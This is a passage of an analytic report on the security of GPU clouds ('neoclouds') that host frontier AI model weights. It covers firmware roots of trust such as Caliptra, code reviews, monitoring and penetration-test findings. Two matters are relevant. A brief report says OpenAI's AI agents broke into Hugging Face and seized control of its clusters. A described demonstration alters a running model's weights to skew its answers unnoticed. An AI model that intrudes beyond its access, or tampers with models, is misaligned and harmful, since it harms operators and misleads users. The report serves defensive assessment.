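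Patching is slower for a company that buys complete servers. AMD lists fixes for Mior and Skyfall dated August 12, 2026, but The Hacker News reports that AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Mior was therefore public before some of its fixes were due. AMD tells customers to get the update from their server's manufacturer, so a neocloud waits for AMD, then for the manufacturer, and then has to schedule the restarts. A hyperscaler that specifies its own boards also waits for AMD but may be able to skip the wait for a manufacturer.

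Google has a further advantage because its researchers helped discover both Skyfall and DDRop, so it presumably knew of them months before most neoclouds did. The biggest buyers can also press chip makers to close such gaps in the next design. A developer can partly offset these advantages by setting its key service to reject any server whose attestation report shows outdated firmware. The cloud then can't run the model until it has installed the fix.

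### Whether TPUs and Trainium are safer

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips don't have NVIDIA's flaws, but the bus attacks still apply if the server's CPU comes from Intel or AMD and the developer relies on that CPU's TEE.

These attacks don't apply if the developer doesn't rely on a TEE, because the host then makes no claim to protect the weights from itself. On a Nitro server with Trainium chips, for example, there is no Intel signature for an attack like TEE.fail to forge, but the developer has to trust Amazon alone.

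There is also less outside evidence about these chips. Anyone can buy a used Xeon server and take it apart, which is how researchers found that a $1,000 kit defeats its encryption. Google and Amazon mostly rent out their accelerators, so few outsiders can examine one in a lab. The SL5 draft assesses Blackwell by name but mentions neither TPUs nor Trainium. Restricted access to the chips makes an attack more expensive to prepare, which helps against a crime syndicate. But a state agency with the resources SL5 assumes might obtain a chip anyway, and could then find weaknesses that independent researchers have had no chance to report.

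## Checking firmware with standard roots of trust and outside reviews

A developer's key service can withhold a model's key from any server with outdated firmware, but only if it has a reliable way to find out what the server is running. Current firmware can also be dangerous, because a genuine copy passes any signature check even if the firmware is flawed. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in data-center BMC firmware and developed nine working exploits.

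A buyer therefore has to know whether a device runs the code its maker signed, and whether that code is sound. Neoclouds can buy help with both. A root of trust can establish whether the device runs the signed code, but somebody has to read the code to look for mistakes.

### How Caliptra identifies a chip and its firmware

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into a CPU, a GPU or the controller of a storage drive. It has its own small processor and encryption circuits, and occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre. CHIPS Alliance (2024), an industry group for open chip designs, maintains the specification and last made major changes to it in July 2025. Caliptra works in these steps:

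1. At the factory, the maker burns a random 512-bit secret into the chip's fuses, which nobody can reset. The fuses hold the secret in scrambled form, and only Caliptra's circuits can unscramble it.
2. Caliptra derives a private key from the secret and never releases it. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key, which serves as the chip's birth certificate.
3. When the chip powers on, Caliptra is among the first parts to start. It runs code fixed in the silicon, uses the secret to derive its keys again, and erases the unscrambled copy.
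4. The rest of the chip starts in stages. Before each stage runs, the previous one computes a hash of its code (a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes) and stores the hash in Caliptra. Engineers call this measured boot.
5. Caliptra derives a further key for each layer of its own firmware, from the previous layer's secret and the new layer's hash.
6. On request, Caliptra signs a report of the stored hashes. The recipient follows a chain of certificates back to the maker and compares the hashes with a list of approved ones.

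The fifth step follows a standard called DICE. In simplified form, the calculation for each layer is:

new secret = HMAC(previous secret, hash of the next firmware)

HMAC is a one-way function, so a layer that receives the new secret can't work out the previous one. If someone alters the firmware, its hash changes, and so do its secret and signing key, so the altered version can't sign reports as the genuine one. For the first layer, the calculation also includes the chip's debug settings, so a chip unlocked for debugging gets a different key from a locked one. The whole process takes less than a fifth of a second.

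Building the root of trust into the chip also makes physical tampering harder. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker can get around a separate root-of-trust chip, for example by putting an interposer on its connection to the firmware storage. Google's original Titan is one such chip. Caliptra is not designed to stop someone who opens the chip's package and probes the circuits, and NVIDIA sets the same limit for its GPUs.

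### A deliberately narrow job

The first version of Caliptra established a chip's identity and recorded what the chip ran. It checked the signature on its own firmware, but the chip's other startup code controlled what else could run. A chip could therefore start with altered firmware and report it accurately, and the operator had to detect the alteration from the report.

The designers kept the job small so that rival companies could agree on it and use the same code. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an article from 2022, quotes a further reason from Bryan Kelly of Microsoft, who warned that security technology gets weaker as companies put other features inside it. Later versions do more, mostly in a second block of circuits that surrounds the original core:

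| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Early 2024 | Device identity, measured boot, signed reports, the owner's approval of Caliptra's own firmware |
| 2.0 | 2025 | Checks on the chip's other firmware before it runs, recovery from damaged firmware, ML-DSA signatures |
| 2.1 | October 2025 | Ownership transfer, ML-KEM, key management for encrypted drives |
| 2.2 | Previewed for October 2026 | USB as another way to load firmware at startup |

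ML-DSA and ML-KEM are American standards that should withstand quantum computers. ML-DSA is for signatures and ML-KEM is for agreeing on encryption keys.

Version 2.0 handles recovery through "streaming boot", in which another part of the server, typically the BMC, sends the firmware to the chip at startup and Caliptra checks it before the chip runs it. This suits bare-metal clouds because tenants can permanently alter less on a device that receives fresh firmware at every startup. An attacker who hijacked the BMC could withhold the firmware, but couldn't substitute their own without valid signatures.

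The drive feature, L.O.C.K., could solve neoclouds' existing problem of proving that they have erased a customer's data. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists "attested secure erase" among L.O.C.K.'s functions, meaning that a drive can provide signed evidence that it has erased its data. A cloud that caches customers' files on drives inside its GPU servers, as CoreWeave does, could give a departing developer this evidence for each drive that held the developer's weights.

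### How a small operator could approve its own firmware

On most purchased hardware, the maker alone decides which firmware is acceptable. Caliptra adds a second signature, from the device's owner. For a neocloud that sets this up, an update to Caliptra's firmware would go as follows:

1. The maker signs the new release and sends it to the neocloud.
2. The neocloud tests the release on a few spare servers, looks for an outside review and adds its own signature.
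3. At the next startup, Caliptra checks both signatures and runs the firmware only if both are valid.
4. Caliptra's report includes a fingerprint of the owner's key, so a developer can check whose approval the server requires.

The third step depends on whether the chip maker includes fuses that record which owner's key to accept. If it does, Caliptra blocks anything without that owner's signature. Otherwise, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware file itself. An attacker who replaced the file could then include a different owner's key, though the file would still need the maker's signature. The unfamiliar key would appear in the report, but someone would have to check the report to notice it.

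Ownership transfer lets a chip's new owner take over this role. CHIPS Alliance describes the purpose of the transfer as "owner-endorsed code integrity", meaning that the current owner has approved the chip's code.

The second signature protects a neocloud against a thief who has the maker's signing key, or a government that compels the maker to sign a malicious update. A Nitro server lacks this second check because AWS is both maker and owner. The neocloud can also refuse a release it considers faulty. It can't write or repair firmware itself, because no firmware runs without the maker's signature.

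A neocloud that signs every release on the day it arrives gains very little. It also has a new key to protect, and if it loses that key, it may not be able to install urgent fixes. The specification allows several owner keys, so an operator can replace one. A small team could follow a simple rule, such as signing only releases that have had an outside review and have run for two weeks on spare machines, with an exception for emergencies.

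Owners can also protect themselves against someone who copied a chip's secret at the factory and could later impersonate that chip. When a new chip arrives, its owner can burn random data into its fuses, and Caliptra then derives a new identity that the thief can't reproduce. The owner has to record this identity over a connection the thief can't intercept, and has to keep its own list of valid identities because there is no general service for revoking them. The fuses have room for only 32 bytes of this data, so a neocloud that buys used servers may find that space already filled.

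Until recently, installing an operator's own identity certificates took separate work for each supplier's devices. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a common method that engineers from Google and AMD were due to present in October 2026. The method currently relies on messages that each supplier defines, but the engineers expect it to become part of version 1.5 of SPDM, the standard protocol for such messages.

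### What a neocloud can order

Buyers need part numbers to tell which chips contain Caliptra, but the public evidence is much thinner than the publicity suggests. In 2022, SemiAnalysis described Caliptra as "going into all datacenter chips" and reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to have it in their own silicon in 2024. *Caliptra 2.1*, a 2025 post by Bryankel on Microsoft's Azure blog, refers to "broad adoption" but names no products. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* also describes cloud providers as increasingly embedding it.

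| Product | Evidence as of late 2026 | Can a neocloud order it? |
|---|---|---|
| Axiado's TCU, a chip that manages a server and checks its firmware | On sale, with Caliptra 1.0 as an option | Probably, through a server maker, if the order specifies Caliptra |
| Google's and Microsoft's own chips | Both companies have committed to Caliptra | No, these chips are for their own clouds |
| AMD's server CPUs | AMD has committed to Caliptra, but the specification names no model | Only when AMD confirms which models contain it |
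| NVIDIA's GPUs and network cards | NVIDIA helps run the project, but the specification doesn't list it among the committed users | Not on this evidence |
| Encrypted drives | Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm helped design L.O.C.K.; Samsung's engineers were still working on certification | Not on this evidence |

The list is probably incomplete, since chip makers don't always advertise which root of trust a part contains. Axiado, the clearest case, has also demonstrated its version of Caliptra on servers with two generations of AMD's EPYC processors. Electronics Media reported in October 2025 that two of Axiado's modules were available to "Tier 1 partners", and that the manufacturer Inventec was integrating Axiado's technology into servers with Blackwell GPUs. Caliptra is optional, so a neocloud that orders such a server should get written confirmation that it is present and switched on.

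Even then, Caliptra would cover the management chip but not the GPUs, which hold the weights. Blackwell GPUs already sign their own reports, so a neocloud doesn't need Caliptra to check them. But it has to handle NVIDIA's reports separately from other vendors', an inconvenience that a common design should remove.

### Whether a shared design makes small buyers equal

Caliptra's supporters argue that it gives every buyer a root of trust as good as those hyperscalers used to design for themselves. It could plausibly reach every buyer, because SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it in the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy. A supplier that builds it in for those two customers has little reason to design a second version without it for everyone else. A neocloud that lacks the bargaining power to require Caliptra would then benefit from Google's.

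The design has also had more outside scrutiny than most security hardware. Bryankel reports that the project publishes its circuit designs, code, tests and validation results, and that outside firms formally verify the design by proving mathematically that its circuits have certain properties. Amazon has published nothing comparable for the Nitro Cards.

Critics can reply that buyers get Caliptra only as part of a company's chip, and that some companies integrate it better than others. CHIPS Alliance wants companies to use the core unmodified, including version 2.1, but it leaves the chip's physical layout, initial programming after manufacture and certification to each company. It strongly recommends, but does not require, defences against attackers who disturb the chip's voltage or measure its power use.

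The most important gap is in measured boot. In the older arrangement, Caliptra records only what the rest of the chip gives it. If a chip's designers forgot to measure one component, the chip would still produce a valid signed report with that component missing. The specification also allows a chip to store at most eight measurements before Caliptra's own firmware is running. A chip that exceeds this limit has to switch off attestation until the next full restart.

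A flaw in another shared design shows why the work around it, such as distributing fixes, matters. In August 2026, AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* disclosed two vulnerabilities in the standard example code that many TPMs depend on. One lets an attacker with administrator rights on a machine, which a bare-metal tenant has, obtain a certificate for a false TPM key and sign false reports with it. The mistake affected dozens of AMD's processor families, and AMD released fixes to computer makers between May 8 and August 19, depending on the product.

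The only ordinary server processors on AMD's list are the EPYC 4004 and 4005, small chips that a builder of large GPU servers wouldn't normally choose. But NVIDIA's free control software relies on the server's TPM for identity and startup measurements, so a neocloud with any affected TPM would have lost part of the basis for its checks. Everyone who uses shared code, including Caliptra, benefits from a good review but is also exposed to any flaw that reviewers miss.

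The operator's share of the work is larger still. A typical GPU server has two CPUs, eight GPUs, a BMC, a DPU and perhaps eight adapters for the back-end network, or 20 devices without counting drives. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs therefore has about 25,000 devices that could each send a signed report. The operator has to collect these reports, keep the list of approved hashes current for every model and version, investigate mismatches and take suspect servers out of use. Hyperscalers have built systems for this over many years. A neocloud can buy the same chips, but they don't make it any safer if it never reads the reports.

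Once Caliptra is in the chips that neoclouds buy, it can bring them close to hyperscalers in the design of one component, the root of trust. It does much less to help them respond quickly and skillfully to what that component reports. Neoclouds also have little influence over the design. Anyone may contribute code or attend meetings, but according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the four founding companies (AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA) decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote.

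### Buying a review of the code

Google and Microsoft can ask a supplier for its source code and have their own engineers read it, which a neocloud usually can't do. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data-center designs, runs a programme called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) that partly makes up for this. A device maker hires an OCP-approved security firm and gives it confidential access to the firmware's source code. The firm publishes a short signed summary of the remaining problems, together with the hash of the exact firmware it examined.

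A cloud with no firmware experts can still use the review, because its software can compare the hash in the summary with the one in a device's attestation report to confirm that the server runs the code the reviewers read. This is a better kind of evidence than NCC Group's review of Nitro, which relied on design documents and interviews. But the maker chooses and pays the reviewer, and a few weeks of reading will not find every flaw.

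A review of one component also doesn't cover the components around it. CHIPS Alliance states that Caliptra's circuits, fixed startup code and firmware have had S.A.F.E. audits. In its 2025 slides, such an audit was still only planned for the software kit that chip makers use to write the surrounding firmware. A chip maker could therefore advertise an audited root of trust even though no independent reviewer has examined most of the chip's firmware. A firmware review also doesn't cover how a particular cloud has configured the firmware, so a BMC with excellent, reviewed code is still easy to break into if it has a factory password.

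A S.A.F.E. summary applies to only one version, so it is out of date once the maker releases the next. Caliptra had four planned releases between February 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six months, and ordinary firmware can change more often. A neocloud that waits for a review of every release leaves known flaws unpatched in the meantime, but if it installs each release at once, it runs code that no outsider has checked. A reasonable compromise is to install urgent fixes immediately and require the maker to have the changes reviewed within a fixed period.

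BMC firmware is harder to check because manufacturers usually ship it as a single signed block. CHIPS Alliance describes a proposal from Microsoft and KonaSense to record and measure each software package inside the block separately. An operator could then tell which servers contain a faulty package, and a reviewer could focus on the packages that changed. The two companies have built a demonstration, but existing servers still have the single block.

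How quickly a maker fixes the flaws others find is a better sign of its firmware's security than the number of published flaws, which buyers sometimes use. Intel, AMD's main competitor in server processors, advertises that AMD reported seven times as many vulnerabilities in its root-of-trust firmware as Intel did in its own from 2023 to 2025 (Intel, 2026). AMD's code may be worse, or AMD may have searched harder and disclosed more.

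### Monitoring the fleet after startup

Reviews and startup checks don't cover what happens after startup, and a server may run for months without a restart. Several companies sell monitoring for this period. Eclypsium (2025), an American security firm, offers "continuous monitoring and hardening" for AI data centers, networks and device supply chains. Such services generally collect the version and hash of each device's firmware, compare them with the manufacturers' releases and lists of known flaws, and alert the operator to anything unexpected.

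Firmware monitoring is probably the quickest form of firmware assurance for a neocloud to buy, because it works with hardware already in the racks and doesn't require a team that can read firmware. It works less well on the servers that matter most, because a frontier developer that rents bare metal controls the operating system and is unlikely to install a program from its host's contractor. The host then has to collect information through the BMC or wait until the tenant leaves. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) points out that a compromised BMC can weaken the controls above it. Altered firmware can also report the expected version number and hash, unless a root of trust signs the measurement.

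The monitoring system needs protection too. It holds a list of every unpatched device in the cloud, which a thief would find very useful.

In October 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration of an attack from beneath a running model. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes it as a joint project with NVIDIA. The researchers changed a model's weights in memory after the usual checks on the model had finished. According to Yam News (2026), the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan and advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The change took less than a minute, and nothing alerted the model's users.

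International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium, which attributes the problem to "an integrity gap" between the files an operator verifies and the model that produces answers. Measured boot can't close this gap because it records what a device loads at startup, not what happens in memory later. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that Eclypsium considers the host machine the easiest target. The company also warns that a small change could make a coding model use insecure patterns more often. This would be a particular concern for an AI developer that uses its own models to write its security software.

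The demonstration concerned sabotage rather than theft, but an attacker who can change weights in memory can often read them too. The published results show what an attacker can do after gaining high-level access to the machine. They don't measure how hard that access is to get at a well-run cloud.

Both companies also have commercial interests. Eclypsium sells monitoring for the layers it showed to be vulnerable. NVIDIA sells the hardware protections it recommends as the remedy, and it had admitted Eclypsium to its start-up programme the previous December. Yam News reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed Eclypsium's findings, which is some reassurance. An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks them. That protection plausibly works for a GPU in confidential mode, but it doesn't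 help a developer that leaves the mode off to avoid slower training.

### Who hears first, and who can demand a fix

Chip makers usually tell some customers about a flaw before they tell the public, so that fixes are ready in time. For example, AMD sent the TPM fix for its two affected EPYC families to server makers on May 31, 2026, and published the flaws on August 11, which gave the server makers about ten weeks to prepare their own updates. A neocloud's advance warning therefore depends on whether its server maker passes the news on.

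A neocloud can negotiate for a place in such early-warning programmes with its server makers and with NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. Members have to keep flaws secret and need staff who can act on incomplete descriptions of them. Membership is still worth having, because without it the neocloud learns of a flaw on the same day as attackers do.

Reviewers and monitoring companies can publish a finding or raise an alarm, but the manufacturer decides whether and when to write and sign a fix. Large customers have the most influence because they can make a fix a condition of their next order. A neocloud that depends on NVIDIA for nearly all its GPUs can't credibly threaten to buy elsewhere.

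A neocloud's contracts with server makers are more promising, since several companies build similar servers around the same GPUs. A purchase contract can set a deadline for fixing serious flaws, require a S.A.F.E. summary for each major firmware release, and let the neocloud return equipment that stays vulnerable. Neoclouds can also buy the same server models as hyperscalers when available, because a flaw that affects Microsoft will get attention sooner. Frontier developers may have more influence over server makers than their hosts do, because developers' orders determine how many servers the hosts buy.

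### When the cryptography itself fails

All of these checks depend on signatures that nobody can forge. An attacker who could break a signature algorithm, through a mathematical weakness or with a quantum computer, could sign malicious firmware in the maker's name, and every root of trust that relied on that algorithm would accept it. The attacker could also forge attestation reports, and a list of approved processors wouldn't help because a forged report could carry the identity of a processor on the list.

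The difficulty of replacing an algorithm depends on where it is:

| Where the algorithm is | Who can replace it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's key service and the cloud's management software | The developer or the neocloud | Weeks to months |
| Updatable firmware in a BMC, network card or GPU | The maker writes and signs the change, and the neocloud installs it | Months |
| Fixed startup code that also supports a second, sound algorithm | The maker and the owner, if the chip lets them require the second one | Months |
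| Fixed startup code with only the failed algorithm | Nobody; the neocloud has to replace the chip | Years |

These times are estimates with some basis in the sources. Server makers had ten weeks to turn a finished AMD fix into updates, which operators then had to install. For new silicon, Google and Microsoft announced Caliptra in 2022 and hoped to have it in their own chips two years later.

An update can't fix the problem in the last row because the first code a chip runs is part of its silicon. New firmware could use a better algorithm for everything else, but the fixed code would still accept a forged signature at the next startup. The operator could only stop an attacker from delivering the forged firmware, by closing every route through which a tenant can write to firmware storage and limiting which staff can install updates. A cloud that already runs its network cards in zero-trust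 mode would have done some of this work.

Caliptra 2.0 avoids this problem by putting two signatures on each certificate, one using the older elliptic-curve type and one using ML-DSA. If the recipient requires both, an attacker has to break both. Similarly, the owner's second signature on firmware protects against a stolen key in any case, but it protects against a broken algorithm only if the owner and the maker don't both depend on that algorithm. Early versions of Caliptra lack ML-DSA, though they support another quantum-resistant method, LMS, for signing firmware. Axiado's documented option is version 1.0, so its buyers should ask whether LMS is in use.

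Replacing a chip's identity is harder than replacing its firmware. The birth certificate depends on a secret in the fuses and on the algorithms in the fixed code, and according to the specification, the identity can't be renewed. In October 2026, Microsoft engineers were due to present a way for a chip to generate new certificates from its internal secrets. This method would help future chips more than those already in servers.

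Hyperscalers have the same problem with silicon they have already installed. Amazon can rewrite the Nitro Cards' firmware but not the code fixed inside them. However, it knows exactly which algorithms its own chips accept and can choose the algorithms for the next generation. A neocloud has to get this information from its suppliers for each device. Before any algorithm fails, it can ask which signatures the device's fixed code accepts, whether the device has a second algorithm, and who can switch off the first.

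## Testing the assembled cloud

A cloud made of good parts can still be insecure if its operator leaves one of them on an unsafe setting. The main public evidence on finished GPU clouds comes from Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis. Between April and July 2026, they tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, with the access an ordinary customer gets. They looked only for flaws that were already public, some for more than three years.

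### What the testers found

The last column of the table covers a frontier developer that rents whole bare-metal servers but may still share the networks, storage and management systems around them.

| Failure | What the testers found | Does renting whole servers avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak separation on shared servers | Programs could get out of their containers; one provider mixed customers on the same machines | Yes |
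| Open management networks | Tenants could reach BMC networks and see details of other customers | No |
| No private front networks | Some providers relied on firewalls alone, or had set up the private networks wrongly | No |
| Missing InfiniBand keys | Tenants could list other customers' machines on the back network | Only if the back network is physically separate |
| Loose storage permissions | Storage servers didn't properly check who could open which volume | No, but encrypting the weights first limits the damage |
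| Shared monitoring | One credential could read every customer's records | No |
| Outdated software | Known flaws remained long after fixes were available | Partly; the host still has to update firmware and management software |

Most of these failures exposed information about other customers rather than those customers' files. The customers included banks, telephone companies, universities, AI labs and one country's national intelligence agency. Nanos and colleagues don't report reaching any developer's secret weights.

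The intelligence agency's data came from the shared monitoring system. The testers' dashboard at first showed another customer's machine by mistake. They then found that the dashboard hid other customers' records, but the credential it used could read all of them. The records included how busy each GPU was, project names and how many requests a model was answering. A thief could use them to find the servers running a valuable model.

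Two providers had misconfigured their InfiniBand keys. One had created a separate partition for its new customer but left the default partition active, so the testers could list 532 machines and connections. At the other, the testers' four servers couldn't contact each other over the back-end network but could find 80 machines on it. This provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing the setup. It also had a single key for logging in to every server in the cluster as administrator, so anyone who stole that key would have had the same access.

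At several providers, a flaw in NVIDIA's container software that became public in 2025 still let a test program escape its container and gain administrator rights on the virtual machine underneath. The virtual machine was a second barrier, which the testers didn't try to break. Their summary also mentions escapes from virtual machines, but they describe only the container escape.

### How one provider's mistakes combined

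The most serious case involved Kubernetes, widely used software that distributes containers across many servers. The provider used the open-source version of vCluster to give each customer what looked like a separate Kubernetes cluster. It chose the "shared nodes" mode, in which different customers' containers run on the same servers.

The testers could see the names of other customers' workspaces and details of the physical machines, so they investigated further. They found three more problems:

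- All the software on the cluster was at least two years out of date.
- The rule that should block traffic between customers by default wasn't working.
- The program that starts and stops containers on each server was reachable from the public internet.

These faults gave an attacker three possible ways to steal other customers' credentials and run commands in those customers' systems, though each fault might have been minor on a well-designed system. The testers built a working version of one attack in an afternoon and used it against a second account that the provider had set up for them.

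One of the other customers on those servers was a well-known company that sells access to open models. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and perhaps changed the answers. Some users let coding agents run commands from those answers unchecked, so the attacker could also have reached those users' computers. The weights of open models aren't secret, but a developer serving a private model on the same servers could have had its weights stolen.

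The provider took a few months to fix the problem, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its maker's recommendations.

The maker, vCluster, confirms the main findings in its reply, *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). It argues that the provider ignored documentation telling clouds to use "private nodes", which give each customer its own servers. Shared nodes are meant for departments of one company that largely trust each other. The company adds that "no boundary survives misconfiguration", including virtual machines and network rules.

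The reply is fair, but the provider may have had a better excuse than it suggests. Private nodes became generally available in August 2025, and this cluster's software predates that. The provider presumably built its service before the recommended mode existed, then neglected to rebuild it. The original design was still a poor choice for a public cloud.

According to vCluster, CoreWeave's earlier service, CoreWeave Classic, also used shared nodes, and the Kubernetes service that CoreWeave built to replace it took years and a large team. Other neoclouds can now buy much of that work, and vCluster has an interest in selling it to them.

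### Fixes and routine upkeep

SemiAnalysis gave providers 90 days to fix each problem before it published anything. All of them met the deadline, and the provider with the shared monitoring system fixed its problem within a week. The testers either checked each fix themselves or received written confirmation, which is weaker evidence.

Some providers were slow to respond or argued with the testers, who then told those providers' customers and investors about the flaws. After an earlier round of tests, one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence about machines that had been visible to other customers. SemiAnalysis refused, and corrected only the month of the test.

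These repairs show that ordinary neoclouds can close the gaps once somebody finds them, but they are weaker evidence of whether the providers would have found the gaps themselves. Only a few of the neoclouds tested had an automated system for following new security notices, and most of the others installed fixes monthly or less often. Nanos and colleagues consider this too slow now that AI models can help turn the public description of a flaw into a working attack.

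Attackers exploit openings like these. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and gained administrator control of several of its Kubernetes clusters. Nanos and colleagues point out that Hugging Face had no rule on the affected cluster to reject containers configured to run with privileged access to a server. Hugging Face isn't a neocloud, but many neoclouds run the same software.

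### Whether better chips would have helped

Nearly all of the failures came from a wrong setting, a poor design or an overdue update. The InfiniBand equipment already supported the keys that keep customers apart, but the providers hadn't set them properly. The same was true of the network card whose private link the testers found exposed. A security chip would not have prevented the design mistake of putting a credential with full access behind every customer's dashboard.

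Hyperscalers can still reasonably claim an advantage. Purchased parts often arrive with permissive defaults, and the operator has to find and change every one. A Nitro Card goes into service with AWS's own software and rules, so technicians have fewer settings to get wrong. But this advantage comes from designing the whole system once and installing it the same way everywhere, and CoreWeave has done much the same with cards it bought from NVIDIA.

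Confidential computing could have limited the damage on the shared servers if each customer had run in a separate confidential virtual machine. But a provider that did not update its software for two years would probably not have kept up with the firmware fixes this protection needs.

### Ratings that put two neoclouds first

SemiAnalysis also rates GPU clouds. Its *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers in September and gave medals to only 19. CoreWeave and Nebius hold the top rating, Platinum, which no hyperscaler received. Google Cloud and Oracle have Gold, while Microsoft's Azure fell to Silver, the same rating as smaller neoclouds such as Lambda and Firmus.

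SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* lists security as one of ten criteria, alongside others such as price, reliability, storage and monitoring, though a developer could easily read the rating as a security ranking. The firm also rates each provider relative to its peers, so a cloud can earn Platinum by being better than weak competitors. vCluster's *AI Cloud Providers · ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide* lists 19 items under security, out of a total that vCluster puts at 142. They cover separation between tenants, network keys, software updates, certificates and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), but none directly tests whether the host's staff can read a tenant's memory.

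Nebius's promotion had little to do with security. *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave* (Scott, 2026) reports that the promotion followed a test in which SemiAnalysis deliberately caused a fault in a rack of NVIDIA chips. Nebius's system detected the fault at once and restored the server in 8 hours and 40 minutes without human help. The ClusterMAX report also cites the high prices Nebius can charge.

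Commercial success is similarly weak evidence. SemiAnalysis (2025) noted that its highest-rated neoclouds had booked nearly $400 billion in future work since it first published ratings, and took this as a sign that buyers found the ratings useful. But those buyers may have cared most about getting GPUs quickly. CoreWeave's *Building for What’s Next* (2025) describes reports like ClusterMAX as "live audits of our engineering judgment", which fits a broad technical review but not a security audit.

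One direct comparison in the August tests favours a neocloud. Nanos and colleagues compared CoreWeave with Azure and found that Azure's NVIDIA driver was older than the minimum safe version in both environments they tested, although Azure passed the checks on its container software. An unnamed provider with a Bronze rating did much worse, failing four checks that Azure passed.

Azure's old driver is good evidence that a hyperscaler can also fall behind on routine updates. It has no bearing on the security hardware beneath the driver, and a frontier developer using bare-metal servers would install its own driver anyway.

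### A buyer's assessment

Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data and AI company Databricks, gave a harsher account in a November 2026 post on X, writing that some "top" neoclouds "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms or physical datacenter security practices". Prior (2026), in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*, reports that Wendell assessed several leading neoclouds and found only one secure enough for customers' work. Prior infers that this one was Nebius, which had already announced that Databricks had chosen its cloud.

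Wendell didn't name any provider that failed or describe any tests. A poor answer in a meeting doesn't prove that the data center is insecure, since the person answering may not run it. Still, Wendell was deciding where to put Databricks' customers' data, so a mistake would have had consequences. The post is one of the few public comments on neoclouds' physical security, which SemiAnalysis didn't test. If one neocloud met the standard, the others could presumably meet it too.

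### How far the evidence goes

In RAND's terms, the tests show that some neoclouds would not stop an SL2 attacker with a budget of $10,000. Renting four eight-GPU servers at $3 per GPU per hour costs about $2,300 a day, and the worst break-in took an afternoon to prepare. Passing the tests shows only that a cloud resists known attacks by another customer. The testers didn't bribe a technician, open a server or look for unknown flaws, as an SL3 or SL4 attacker might.

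It is hard to tell how common the failures are. The 25 providers all agreed to supply a cluster, so they may be more confident about their security than the rest of the market. They also knew who the customer was and could prepare, although at least one supplied an unfinished cluster that may have been worse than what it normally sells. Nanos and colleagues don't count how many providers had each failure, so the "most" in their title is hard to check.

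They also leave out most of the providers' names. This gave the providers time to fix the problems, but a developer can't use the findings to rule any provider out.

Frontier developers learn less from the tests than smaller customers do. ClusterMAX rates managed clusters, in which the provider sets up and maintains the software, and is written for startup founders who have never run a large group of servers. Frontier developers prefer bare metal, and SemiAnalysis tested providers that offer only bare metal less thoroughly.

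There is even less evidence on hyperscalers. In a talk published by InfoQ, a SemiAnalysis speaker said the firm tests more than 100 clouds, including the hyperscalers. But the August article gives individual results only for Azure, and those concern software versions. It doesn't show whether Amazon's or Google's separation between customers would have withstood the same attempts.

Hyperscalers do get more scrutiny from outside researchers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle publish rules that protect researchers who report flaws responsibly, and Microsoft and Google offer rewards of more than $100,000 for the most serious flaws. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays for such reports. Most of the others offer researchers little more than a contact address.

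SemiAnalysis has commercial interests in the market it rates. Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor* reports that the companies SemiAnalysis writes about are often its paying clients, and that its founder, Dylan Patel, owns shares in about 20 startups. Scott adds that Patel has disclosed an investment in Fluidstack, a neocloud. ClusterMAX 3.0 moved Fluidstack to "Unavailable", a category for services that SemiAnalysis can't test, so Fluidstack received no medal despite Patel's investment.

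These interests could bias the firm in either direction, since an alarming article attracts subscribers while a harsh rating may upset a client. They matter more for the medals, which involve judgment, than for the technical findings, which a provider can check on its own systems. vCluster confirmed the worst case even though it had a commercial reason to dispute it. But vCluster isn't neutral either, because the ClusterMAX criteria recommend its product by name and it uses the recommendation in its marketing.

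### An acceptance test for a rented cluster

A developer can run its own tests before it loads real weights. It needs the provider's written permission, and it needs a second account in its own name so that it never has to touch another customer's data. SemiAnalysis offers a free program that takes a few minutes to compare a cluster's software with the current minimum versions, but the program covers only a small part of what SemiAnalysis's testers examined.

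NVIDIA already supports some of the demands below. Its *Security and Identity Management*, part of the company's requirements for AI clouds, calls for strict separation of customers' networks, data and computing. It also calls for a restricted BMC network that staff can enter only through a hardened intermediate server, and for wiping drives and GPU memory between customers. A developer can copy these requirements into its contract, and a neocloud that depends on NVIDIA will find it hard to call them unreasonable.

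The developer should repeat the tests every few months and after any major change to the cluster, because a later update can undo a correct setting.

| Check | Who does it | Passing result | Failure behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare drivers, container software and firmware with current minimum versions | Developer | Nothing has a known serious flaw | Azure's old driver; the Bronze provider's four failed checks |
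| Ask when the provider installed its last five urgent fixes | Provider supplies records | Days after release, not the next monthly round | Slow patching at most of the neoclouds tested |
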